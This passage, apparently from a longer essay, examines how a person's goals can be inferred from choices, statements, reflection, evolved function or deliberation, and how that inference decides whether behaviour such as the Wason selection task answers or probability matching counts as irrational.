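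The length of a program also depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair needs a long program, but we would first have to know which pair is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. They also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and reach much the same result.

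### Noise and strength of preference

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, and a common model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain. For two options, the logistic choice model is

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / [exp(β × u(a)) + exp(β × u(b))]

Here u(a) and u(b) are the utilities, and β measures how closely the agent's choices follow them. She chooses at random if β is 0, and nearly always picks the option with higher utility if β is large.

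Suppose she picks a 80 per cent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing P(a) by P(b) gives exp(β × [u(a) − u(b)]) = 4, and therefore

β × [u(a) − u(b)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Her choices fix this product but neither of its factors:

| β | u(a) − u(b) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Strongly prefers a, but chooses carelessly |
| 1 | 1.39 | In between |
| 10 | 0.139 | Slightly prefers a, and chooses carefully |
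| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers b, but tends to pick what she likes less |

Watching her choose between a and b a thousand more times would only make us surer that she picks a 80 per cent of the time. A third option helps a little. If she picks b over c with odds of 16 to 1, the product of β and the gap for that pair is ln 16, which is twice ln 4. If β is the same for both pairs, the gap between b and c is therefore twice the gap between a and b. The model also predicts that she will pick a over c with odds of 64 to 1, so we can test the model by offering her that choice.

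Although the scale of utility is arbitrary, the difference between the positive rows of the table matters when behaviour changes. Suppose Mia takes the park route on 80 per cent of mornings in spring and 60 per cent in winter, so that the product falls from 1.39 to about 0.41. Two explanations would fit these percentages equally well. She may care less about the park when the trees are bare, in which case her goal has changed and there is nothing to criticise. Or she may be half asleep on dark mornings and often miss the turning, in which case she is choosing less well.

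The logistic model treats all errors as random, so it gives wrong estimates of people's preferences when they make the same mistake regularly. If someone resolves every night to take the stairs at work but takes the lift on four mornings out of five, the model implies that she prefers the lift. Owain Evans and colleagues have written programs that estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. Using such a program, researchers could conclude that she wants to take the stairs but gives in to temptation. But they have to supply the list of possible biases, which means deciding in advance what would count as a mistake.

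### What else an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a person's goal, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about the person's rewards or planning, which no amount of behaviour could establish. They compare this to Hume's remark that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

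Fairly modest assumptions might be enough to identify an agent's goal. We could assume that people usually pick what they want when the choice is simple, they are wide awake and they know what each option involves. If an agent always picks a over b in such conditions, this assumption rules out the possibilities that she is trying to minimise her reward or that her planning ignores rewards. Once we know that she values a, we can watch her try to get it in harder conditions and see where her planning fails. A defender of process-based definitions could accept the assumption without counting every choice as rational, because it covers only easy choices.

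A bolder assumption, used in resource rationality, is that people make the best use of their limited minds. An observer could then look for goals that a person's apparent biases would serve efficiently, given those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could in theory explain many biases as good uses of limited computation in the environments where our ancestors lived. They object that it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

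The goal we infer from behaviour can depend on what we assume about the agent. Suppose a shopper buys a certain perfume only after seeing a manipulative advertisement for it. She may be rational and want the perfume whenever she has seen the advertisement, or she may never want it and reason badly when she sees the advertisement. Both descriptions fit her behaviour. If we assume that people always buy what they want, we have to accept the first, which suits the advertiser. If we instead assume that her wants don't change with the advertisement, we can call the purchase a mistake.

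An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. If Alice calls, the better hand takes the money. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, any choice that helps one goal harms the other equally.

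Alice calls. Suppose we could read the procedure in her head, and that it is one of these:

| Procedure | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | From the cards | If the chance is above 50 per cent |
| Love | From Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below 50 per cent |

Under the money procedure, she calls because her cards are very good, while under the love procedure she calls because Bob's confidence has persuaded her that she will lose. The action is the same, but we could tell whether she was playing to win if we knew which procedure she used.

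This takes us beyond behaviour, which suits a process-based definition. But it works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is Alice's estimate of that chance. A label in a computer program can be wrong, and a brain has no labels. To find out what a pattern of nerve cells stands for, we would have to see what causes it and what it leads her to do, and then interpret that evidence too.

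## Experiments where the assumed goal decides who is irrational

We could identify Alice's goal in playing her poker hand by reading the procedure in her head. Psychologists usually can't do that, but they can give many people the same problem, change one detail and see whether the answers change. In two classic experiments, most people seemed to reason badly. Critics replied that the participants were reasoning well, but with a different goal or different expectations about the world than the experimenters assumed.

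### Choosing a goal for the mind

The psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis in 1990. Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, tries to predict what people do by assuming that their minds respond optimally to the demands of their environment. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, list his six steps:

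1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about its computational limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare this with how people behave.
6. Refine the theory and repeat.

There is no rule for choosing the goal in step 1. If people's behavior doesn't match the predictions from step 4, a theorist can conclude that they reason badly, but she can also assume they have a different goal or change the model of their environment. Resource rationality, which accounts for the time and effort of thinking, leaves her just as free to choose the goal. Anderson regarded optimality as a hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. Those predictions are a weaker test the more the theorist may change after seeing the results.

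### Four cards

Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. An experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Only a vowel with an odd number on the other side would break the rule. The A could have an odd number on its back and the 7 could have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn. Nothing on the back of the K or the 2 could break the rule. In an early set of results, 4 per cent of people chose the A and the 7. The most popular answers were the A and the 2 (46 per cent) and the A alone (33 per cent).

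Psychologists took the A and the 7 as the correct answer partly because of Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a general law but never confirm it. Oaksford and Chater assumed the participants had a different goal, to learn as much as possible about whether the rule holds. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could ask people who feel well whether they have eaten tripe, and a single yes would refute the claim. But few people eat tripe, so you would hear "no" nearly every time and learn very little. You would probably learn more by asking people who feel sick, even though their answers couldn't refute the claim.

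To make this exact, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. Either every vowel has an even number on its back, or letters and numbers are unrelated. They measure a person's uncertainty about the hypotheses in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H)

Her uncertainty is 1 bit if she thinks both are equally likely, and 0 if she is sure of one. The expected information gain from a card is her uncertainty before turning it minus her average uncertainty afterwards.

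Suppose that only 10 per cent of cards have vowels and that a card without a vowel has a 10 per cent chance of an even number. The number behind the A is certain to be even if the rule holds, but has only a 10 per cent chance of being even if letters and numbers are unrelated. Someone who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty and expects an even number 55 per cent of the time. Seeing one would raise her confidence in the rule to 91 per cent and leave 0.44 bits of uncertainty, while an odd number would leave none. On average, turning the A would leave 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits, a gain of 0.76 bits.

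The same calculation for the other cards gives the second column below. The third column uses 50 per cent in place of 10 per cent, and the last shows how often people turned each card in 34 versions of the task with 845 participants, which Oaksford and Chater collected from 13 studies:

| Card | Gain if vowels and even numbers are rare | Gain if they are common | People who turned it |
|---|---|---|---|
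| A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Oaksford and Chater averaged over a range of rare values and got 0.76, 0.20, 0.09 and 0 for the four cards. These numbers rank the cards in the order people prefer them, so choices that looked like a failure of logic might be a sensible way to gather evidence.

But the third column shows that changing the goal isn't enough to vindicate the participants, because the argument depends as much on what they believe as on what they want. If vowels and even numbers are common, someone who wants only information should turn the A and the 7, as Popper would. To get the popular answer, we also have to assume that people expect the properties mentioned in a rule to be rare, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption.

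Nobody thinks that one number in ten is even, but Oaksford and Chater argue that people bring expectations from ordinary life, where most words for properties apply to few things, as "tripe eater" does. They also have some independent evidence from Anderson's model of how people judge causes in a different kind of experiment. The model fitted best when it assumed that people expected a cause to be present about 25 per cent of the time and its effect about 27 per cent. Critics replied that half the letters on the table are vowels and half the numbers are even, so people have no reason to think either is rare there.

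Another critic, Donald Laming, disputed the statistics and argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic after all. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater rejected his analysis but modified their own model to deal with data that two other critics, Jonathan Evans and David Over, had said it couldn't explain. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers later asked why people who wanted information would stop after one or two cards if other cards would also reduce their uncertainty.

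Evans had found that people tend to turn over whichever cards the rule mentions. This habit would also lead them to turn the A and the 2, without any thought about information. Oaksford and Chater say that their analysis describes which behaviour is best and can stay neutral about how people produce it. They call the behaviour adaptively rational, meaning well suited to its environment. A process-based definition judges the process instead, so to apply it we would have to know what the process was and how well it works elsewhere.

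The habit and the information account are hard to separate even when the rule contains a negation. If the rule is "if there is an A, there is *not* a 2", people mostly turn the A and the 2, which is now the logically correct choice. We would expect this if they turn whatever the rule mentions. But we would also expect them to turn the 2 if they choose the more informative number card, because "not a 2" is true of most cards, so the rarity assumption fails and the 2 becomes the more informative of the two. Later experiments are better evidence against a blind habit, because the preference for the mentioned cards disappeared with realistic material or less ambiguous wording.

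### Changing the odds and the stakes

If people choose cards to gain information, their choices should change when the properties become common. In one variant, participants learned that there were 15 black and 15 white shapes, and had to test whether all the triangles were black while asking to see as few shapes as possible. Every participant asked for all 15 white shapes, any of which could have refuted the claim by being a triangle, and nobody asked for more than 9 black ones. Because half the shapes were black, looking mainly at the white ones is also the right choice under the information account.

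Kris Kirby (1994) varied the odds more directly. His participants checked whether a computer had made mistakes when it printed cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus on the other. Some tested the rule that a 0 always has a plus on its back, and others the rule that any number from 1 to 1,000 does. The minus card is one of the two that could expose a mistake:

| Card | Rule about 0 | Rule about 1 to 1,000 |
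|---|---|---|
| A number the rule mentions | 78% | 55% |
| Plus | 60% | 41% |
| Minus | 49% | 73% |
| A number the rule doesn't mention | 29% | 48% |

Kirby assumed that people look for violations and weigh the chance of finding one against the consequences of being wrong. This explains why more people turned the minus card under the second rule, since nearly every number could then be a violation. But he hadn't predicted the other three changes, and Oaksford and Chater could fit all four. This is evidence for their choice of goal, though they had some freedom in how they fitted Kirby's results. For example, Kirby told participants in his second experiment that the computer made errors 10 per cent of the time, but Oaksford and Chater used 1 per cent because they thought nobody would believe the higher figure.

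Other experimenters supplied the goal themselves. Suppose the rule is that passengers who have been inoculated against cholera may enter the country. An immigration officer wants to catch people who enter without an inoculation, while a traveller wants to know whether officials turn away people who have had one. Oaksford and Chater model this by giving 5 points for finding the relevant kind of case and subtracting 0.1 for each card turned. They average over many possible proportions of inoculated and entering passengers:

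| Card | Expected points for the officer | Expected points for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| Refused entry | −0.10 | 2.31 |
| Inoculated | −0.10 | 2.23 |
| Not inoculated | 1.03 | −0.10 |

Participants who imagined enforcing rules like this mostly chose the first and last cards, while those who imagined themselves on the other side mostly chose the middle two. Both groups had the same rule, so an experimenter who assumed that everyone was looking for cheating passengers would have called the second group irrational.

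Kirby changed the stakes in a similar task, where participants played an employee checking for under-age drinkers. One card showed a customer aged four. In the basic version, 71 per cent of people checked what the child was drinking. The figure was 39 per cent when they might lose their job for bothering an innocent customer, and 80 per cent when they might lose it for missing a guilty one. People evidently adjust their choices to their goal. These results don't show which goal people had in Wason's original task, where they had no role to play and no stakes.

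Wason's attempts to teach the logical answer are more relevant to that question. He led participants to agree that a vowel with an odd number would refute the rule, and eventually turned over the equivalent of the 7 to reveal a vowel. By the last trial, only 42 per cent chose the two logically correct cards. Along the way, some people who had first chosen only the A added both the 7 and the 2. Oaksford and Chater explain this by how people rank the cards. Someone persuaded that the 7 is worth turning should also think the 2 is worth turning, because she regards the 2 as more informative. But confusion could also explain why more than half never reached the logical answer. Many of them may not have understood which cards could refute the rule, even after Wason had made refutation the explicit goal.

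### Guessing the next light

The other experiment is the prediction task that Simon described, with red and green lights in place of Xs and Os. The red light comes on about 70 per cent of the time. Psychologists say that people who predict red about that often are probability matching, and that people who always predict it are maximising. Matching gets 58 per cent of predictions right and maximising 70 per cent.

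In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) attribute matching to a search for patterns. A person who suspects that green follows two reds will predict green fairly often, and because her guesses follow what she has seen, she will end up predicting each colour about as often as it appears. In earlier studies, people doing a second task that occupied their verbal memory maximised more, and so made more correct predictions, presumably because they had no capacity left to look for patterns. But Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to discover a pattern when there was one.

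We can estimate when the search is worthwhile. Suppose a searcher gets every prediction right if there is a pattern and 58 per cent right if there isn't, while a maximiser always gets 70 per cent. If f is the proportion of sequences with a pattern, searching is better when

100f + 58(1 − f) > 70

which means that f must be above about 29 per cent. Real patterns take time to find, so the true figure would be higher. But outside the laboratory, many sequences do have patterns, and a person who assumed otherwise would never learn a bus timetable.

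On this explanation, matchers are trying to predict correctly, as the experimenters assumed, but they expect something different of the sequence than the experimenters do. In the selection task, rarity was likewise a matter of what participants expected.

We can test the explanation by removing any possibility of a pattern. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of students to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes, and to imagine winning a prize for each correct guess. Green was the most likely colour for every envelope, and the students got no feedback between guesses. Only 42 per cent of one class and 38 per cent of the other chose green all five times. About 30 per cent matched, by choosing two greens and one each of blue, yellow and brown. Koehler and James (2009) used real money in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* and also found that people kept matching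 when they couldn't identify or exploit a pattern.

So pattern-seeking can't be the whole explanation, unless people look for patterns even where doing so is plainly useless. James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, suggest that matching comes from people's expectations about the whole series. Before ten rounds, people expect a total such as seven reds and three greens, and then make predictions that add up to it. In three experiments, James and Koehler found less matching when they made people less likely to form these expectations or to think them relevant. If this explanation is right, matchers want correct predictions but are misapplying a generally useful process.

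It is also hard to find another goal that would justify matching. Caution is not a reason to spread guesses as investors spread their money. If the rounds are independent, maximising gives a 38 per cent chance of at least eight correct predictions out of ten, while matching gives only 12 per cent. Maximising is also better for any other target, so anyone who simply prefers more correct predictions to fewer should maximise, however cautious she is.

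Matching can be the better strategy when the goal is a perfect score. Suppose the player knows that exactly seven of the next ten lights will be red. If she always predicts red, she will get seven right. If she predicts seven reds and three greens in a random order, she will average only 5.8, but she has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all ten. She should therefore match if she counts anything less than ten as total failure. Many experimenters make this goal less attractive by paying for each correct prediction.

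### Telling a bad process from a different goal

A person who matches because she wants something else should see no reason to change when someone explains maximising to her. When Koehler and James described maximising to their participants, many who had matched rated it as the better strategy. This is good evidence that they had the usual goal but had failed to think of the best way to reach it. The inference doesn't assume that they had chosen well, so it avoids the circularity of inferring Dana's goal from her chess. But some of them may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear.

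Schulze and colleagues (2020) mention evidence that small groups can recognise matching as a mistake and stop doing it, even when many members start out with a different view. They also think matching sometimes results from strategies well adapted to complex environments, so the same behaviour may be a mistake in one setting and sensible in another.

In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy gave participants large payments, regular feedback and long training. All three helped, and many participants came to choose the better option consistently. This suggests that matching is often a stage in learning. Rational choice theory requires only that people *eventually* choose the better option every time, and a short experiment may end before they have learned to do so.

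However, each of these measures could work for more than one reason. Payment may make people think harder about the same goal, or it may replace a goal such as keeping themselves amused. When Ana's prize rose from $40 to $100, it became rational for her to do a full calculation, although her abilities hadn't changed. Training may teach people a better method or convince them that the sequence really is random. The effect of feedback is the easiest to interpret because feedback doesn't pay people to want anything different, but a running score might still make someone who was playing for fun want to win.

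People who preferred maximising scored significantly higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who preferred matching. This supports the view that matching is a mistake, since we would expect the opposite if matching were the cleverer strategy. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who do well on tests may also be better at guessing what an experimenter counts as success. The result is also hard to compare with Gaissmaier and Schooler's, because finding a pattern in a sequence and choosing the best policy for a random one are different skills.

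A single explanation may not fit everyone. Koehler and James, in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, discuss "smart" and "dumb" versions of both matching and maximising. A person may predict red every time because she has worked out that it is best, or because she is bored and keeps pressing the same button. Either way she gets 70 per cent right, but only in the first case has she chosen her method by a process that would serve her well if the task changed.

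### The charge that these models can fit anything

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, complain that theorists have too much freedom when they try to show that people are nearly optimal. In one of their examples, from football, goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Kickers are most likely to score if they aim for the upper left or right of the goal, but they usually shoot low.

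Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) defended the players by assuming they had different goals. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding if he stood still than if he jumped, because jumping shows that he tried. A kicker who misses the goal has only himself to blame, while a kicker whose shot is saved can give some of the credit to the goalkeeper. If we include these feelings in their utility functions, both may be choosing optimally.

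Bowers and Davis accept that this is plausible. They object that if goalkeepers had waited and kickers had aimed high, theorists would have called that optimal too, by assuming that the goals were saving and scoring. The players' behaviour therefore could not have counted against the conclusion that footballers choose optimally.

They make a similar complaint about Wason's selection task. In another kind of experiment, people hear "if A then 2" and "A", and judge whether "2" follows. To fit the results of 65 such experiments, Oaksford and Chater's approach has to assume that the properties are common. Oaksford and Chater reply that people treat the rule as an assertion in this experiment and as a guess to be tested in the selection task, so they have different expectations in each. This may be true, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the goal of gaining information. In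 a later review, *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater argue that a revised version of their model still explains the selection task better than its competitors.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love also thought that theorists too rarely compare several optimal models with different assumptions. *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011) argues that such models are limited when they neglect psychological mechanisms, and favours work that combines the two. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that the evidence for probabilistic models may look stronger than it is because of how researchers select the tasks and the models.

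Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis have misunderstood what Bayesian models are for. They argue that behaviour can be judged optimal or not only once the problem is specified, so a model is a claim about which problem people are solving. A particular model can fail and should be tested with new predictions, but the general approach, like the germ theory of disease, can't be refuted this way. They add that rival kinds of model have at least as many adjustable parts, though these are harder to see.

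This is a reasonable defence of rational analysis as a way of generating hypotheses, but it makes the approach less useful for showing that people are rational, because it reintroduces the circularity in Dana's case. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis say that the analysis can't begin without assuming that people are nearly optimal, and that in practice its success is then treated as evidence that people are nearly optimal.

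A model's fit to people's answers is more informative when the theorist has fewer choices to make. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man who is now 39 will live. Everyone could agree that the goal was an accurate guess, and the researchers took the expected life spans from real statistics instead of adjusting them to fit the answers. The students' predictions were often close to the best possible ones, though they could easily have been far off. But Michael Mozer and colleagues fitted the same results equally well with a crude rule that used only two remembered cases. Later experiments favoured Griffiths and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model over that rule, though Bowers and Davis point out that other simple methods might work equally well. For example, a student could remember that people live to about 75 and add a few years for anyone already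 older.

A theorist could reduce her freedom in the football example too, by measuring how bad each goalkeeper feels about conceding a goal after standing still and using this to predict who will jump early. If the goalkeepers who don't mind standing still jump just as early as the rest, these feelings don't explain why goalkeepers jump early.

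## Goals taken from statements, reflection, function or deliberation

To find out why a goalkeeper jumps early, we could ask him. He might say that he is trying to save the penalty, or admit that he hates to look as if he has given up. We can use his answer to judge his jumping because we didn't infer it from his jumping. We could also take his goal to be what he would want after thinking it over, what natural selection shaped his reactions to achieve, or whatever he settles on once he has worked out what "playing well" means. Each approach works for only some people.

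### Taking people at their word

Asking people what their goals are is most useful when they act on false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. An observer who knew what was in the bottle and saw her pour it might think she wanted to drink petrol, but she could tell him she wanted a gin and tonic. We could then criticise her for not checking the bottle, while still understanding what she was trying to do.

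We should ask people what they intend rather than what they want. A person may want a BMW but not intend to take a job that would pay for one, so she isn't failing at a goal by not saving up. If every want counted as a goal, nearly everyone would be failing at many goals they had never adopted.

People can be wrong about their own intentions. A man who has moved his shopping trip from Friday to Thursday may forget the change and say he intends to go on Friday. We can correct this mistake by reminding him. Self-deception is harder to correct because the person has a motive for getting it wrong.

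Suppose Greg coaches his son's football team and sincerely says that he wants the children to enjoy themselves. He picks only the strongest players and shouts at anyone who loses the ball. The team wins the league, and half the children give up football. Greg is a terrible coach if we go by his stated goal and a good one if he really wants to win. He may be deceiving himself, or he may honestly believe that children enjoy nothing as much as winning. To find out which, we could show him what the children say. If he starts giving everyone a turn, he was probably honest and misinformed. If he finds reasons to ignore them, we have some evidence that he cares more about the league. But then we are relying on his behaviour again, and on assumptions about how an honest coach would respond.

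Statements are also a poor guide when a person has conflicting aims. Ana may intend to finish her dissertation by September and also to spend August travelling, although she knows she can't do both. We can tell that her intentions are incoherent without knowing which matters more to her. But to judge whether two hours of writing a day is a sensible routine, we need to know which intention she would give up, and she may not have decided.

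### Desires about desires

A person can describe all his desires honestly and still leave us unsure which of them is his goal. John enjoys smoking but wishes he didn't want to smoke. He buys cigarettes by the carton because they are cheaper that way, which is sensible if his goal is to smoke as cheaply as possible but foolish if his goal is to stop.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires like John's wish not to want cigarettes, which he called second-order desires. He called creatures without such desires "wantons", including babies and, he thought, all nonhuman animals. The LessWrong post *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces a discussion of Frankfurt's idea by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, from which I took the example of John. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) Stanovich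 says philosophers have tended to treat a person's highest-level desire as that of his true self. On that view, John's goal is to stop smoking, and buying cartons is a bad way to pursue it. This seems right for a reluctant smoker, who would probably be grateful to be told that a full cupboard makes it harder to stop.

But John can also reflect on his second-order preference. He may find that it matters more to him than smoking does, which gives him a further motive to see a doctor or keep out of smoky bars. Or he may find that he cares more about smoking than about wanting to stop, and over time he may stop wishing he were different. He could then ask what he thinks of that judgement, and so on without end. Stanovich suggests that three levels above the original desire is a realistic limit for most people, but reaching that limit doesn't show that John's last judgement is right.

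Stanovich therefore gives no level of desire special authority. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair a rotten boat at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they may be standing on a rotten one. Suppose a woman's parents taught her to be ashamed of reading novels, and she now wishes she didn't enjoy them. Her second-order desire seems to be the rotten plank, even though it is at a higher level than her love of novels.

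A commenter on the post asked how we can distinguish a real second-order preference from a mere belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. One reply was to ask whether smoking actually is bad, and whether people with such preferences tend to do well. Another reply was that "bad" and "do well" depend on values. We would need to know John's values to decide which of his desires to count, but we were examining his desires to find out his values.

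*Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), also by Stanovich, distinguishes the ability to form second-order preferences from the motive to examine one's desires. Someone may be able to ask whether she wants to have her current ambitions but never do so. To identify her goal by reflection, we would have to work out what she would want if she did reflect.

### What a better-informed person would want

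According to full-information accounts, a person's real goal, or her real good, is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. Lois would not have wanted her fish if she had known about the salmonella, so eating it was not what she really wanted. Some defenders ask instead what the informed person would want for her uninformed self. A tourist who knew every street in Venice would not need a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

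The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati object that there may be no single viewpoint from which a person could be fully informed. Suppose Nadia, aged nineteen, is choosing between entering a convent and becoming a touring musician. To be fully informed, she would need to know what it is like to live each life, which a description can't fully tell her. Living both lives and then comparing them wouldn't fully inform her either, because part of what it is like to be a nun who entered at nineteen is never having known anything else, and a woman who remembers twenty years on tour cannot have that experience.

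We could try to avoid this by having her live each life with no memory of the other, then restoring all her memories at the end. But she would still have to judge both lives with one set of tastes. Twenty years of silence may have taught her to love it, while twenty years of touring may have made her restless. If her tastes come mostly from whichever life she lived last, she will choose that life, and full information gives us no reason to prefer one order to the other. The nineteen-year-old might also wonder why she should want what either older version of herself wants.

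The objection is strong for choices that would change the chooser, but it has little force in Lois's case, because she would leave the fish alone however we informed her about the salmonella. We often don't need a single informed viewpoint to judge a method. If every informed version of Nadia would want her to avoid crippling debts, we can criticise how she uses her credit card without knowing whether she should become a nun.

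The requirement that the person think clearly raises a second difficulty. We can judge thinking about questions of fact by how well it leads to the truth. But when Nadia thinks about what to want for its own sake, we can't use a process-based definition to judge whether she is thinking well until we specify what her thinking should achieve.

### What natural selection shaped people to do

Function is most useful as a guide to goals when nobody can state or reflect on them. Ground squirrels give an alarm call when they see a hawk, and they give the same call when a zoologist flies a hawk-shaped drone. Natural selection favoured the call because it helped squirrels deal with hawks, so calling at a drone is a mistake. This is true even if a squirrel makes the mistake every time, because the call's function comes from its history and not from how the squirrel uses it now.

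Some evolutionary psychologists apply the same standard to human reasoning, counting a mental process as rational if it is well designed for a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors repeatedly faced. This is a process-based definition that specifies the goal. When experimenters find that people reason badly about probabilities, these psychologists can reply that the experiments may have posed problems the human mind did not evolve to solve.

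The drawback is that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things. A couple who use contraception reliably for thirty years because they don't want children have chosen a good method, though it prevents them from passing on their genes. Stanovich calls success at spreading genes "evolutionary rationality" and contrasts it with instrumental rationality. A Prospect review of his work points out that the two often coincide, because genes generally spread better if their carriers stay alive. Anderson also accepted the distinction. He granted that someone could argue for optimising money or happiness, but his evolutionary approach did not assume those goals.

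Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, argue that the distinction helps to explain who gives which answer in experiments. They gave people three versions of Wason's card problem and compared the average scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, of those who chose the textbook answer and those who didn't:

| Rule to check | Chose the textbook cards | Their average SAT score | Everyone else's |
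|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about travel destinations | 17 of 214 | 1,270 | 1,187 |
| Beer drinkers must be over 21 | 143 of 215 | 1,206 | 1,170 |
| A manager must approve sales over $30 | 127 of 214 | 1,198 | 1,189 |

The difference is large for the destinations rule, the kind of problem where critics say participants gather information sensibly. It is much smaller for beer drinkers, and for sales it could easily be due to chance. In a problem like the one about Bill the jazz-playing accountant, the 29 of 150 people who avoided the error scored 82 points higher on average than the rest.

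Stanovich and West suggest that quick, automatic thinking is tuned to spreading genes, while slow, deliberate thinking mostly serves the whole person. More able people would then be better at overriding an automatic answer that doesn't suit their own goals. The suggestion fits these results, but we can't tell from test scores which goal a mental process serves. As with probability matching, high scorers may just be better at guessing which answer the experimenter wants.

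The pattern also has exceptions. In one problem, a patient tests positive for a disease, and the probability that the patient has it is slightly under 2 per cent. People who put the probability above 90 per cent had higher cognitive ability than people whose answers were close to the correct figure. Stanovich and West got a similar result with a problem about a witness to a taxi accident. They note that psychologists and philosophers have long disputed the standard answers to both problems, and they suspect that people who gave those answers didn't reach them by the required reasoning. Their explanation may be right, but it makes ability a less straightforward guide to which answer is rational.

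Even if we knew the function of every mental process, we could only use that knowledge to judge how well each process did what natural selection favoured it for. Learning that her sweet tooth had helped her ancestors survive on scarce food would not give a person a reason to eat more cake.

### Working out what a good evening is

Ana has Friday evening free and wants to have a good one. She can go to a concert, have dinner with her friend Leila, or stay at home. Suppose she has kept a record of ten evenings of each kind:

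| Plan | Heard something new | Had a long talk with a friend | In bed by eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Dinner with Leila | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Staying at home | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Each plan is the most reliable way to get one of these results. The question of which plan most reliably produces a good evening has no answer until Ana decides what would make this evening good. More data of the same kind won't help her. She could count how often she called an evening good the next morning, but then she would also be choosing one definition of the goal over another, since she may have loved the concerts that night and regretted them in the morning.

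Aristotle said that we deliberate about means. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson all argued that we deliberate about ends as well, and Wiggins and Richardson emphasised what philosophers call specification, which is turning a vague end into one definite enough to act on. When Ana decides that a good evening would be one spent talking to Leila, she has worked out what a good evening would consist of, rather than what would cause one.

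A defender of the older view could reply that parts of an end are also means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that playing one measure of a sonata helps bring about the playing of the sonata by being part of it, and many philosophers count this as a means. Perhaps the talk with Leila is a means to a good evening in the same way. But a pianist can look at the score to see which measures belong to the sonata, whereas Ana has nothing similar to consult about what belongs to a good evening.

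Many of the most important ends are vague, such as being a good parent or having an interesting career, and specification deals well with them. Choices, statements and idealised preferences often can't make these ends definite, because the person may not have had a definite end before thinking about it.

This approach deals badly with people who specify an end to suit themselves. A man who prefers his office to his home can decide that being a good father means earning as much as possible, and by that standard he is doing very well. If people may specify their ends however they please, the triviality objection applies again.

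### A standard for specifying ends

To criticise the father, we need a standard for specifying ends. We could treat specification as a search for what he wanted all along. His specification would then be a belief about himself, which we could judge as true or false. We could then criticise him if he privately knows that his children need more from him. This standard doesn't help with Ana, who may have had no settled preference between music and conversation until she thought about it.

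Richardson answers that a specification should cohere with the person's other ends. Suppose Ana has promised to help her sister move house at seven on Saturday morning. A late concert would make that miserable, so she has a reason not to specify a good evening as one spent hearing new music. But dinner and staying at home both fit with her promise, and several other plans might too. Coherence doesn't exclude the father's specification either, if his other ambitions are all about his career.

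A third standard is whether the person still accepts the specification after she has lived with it. We could count how often Ana's way of making vague ends definite gave a result she was glad of a month later. This treats specification as a process with a success rate, so it suits a process-based definition. However, people can get used to a poor specification. Someone who specifies a good life as one without disappointments, and therefore never attempts anything difficult, may be content.

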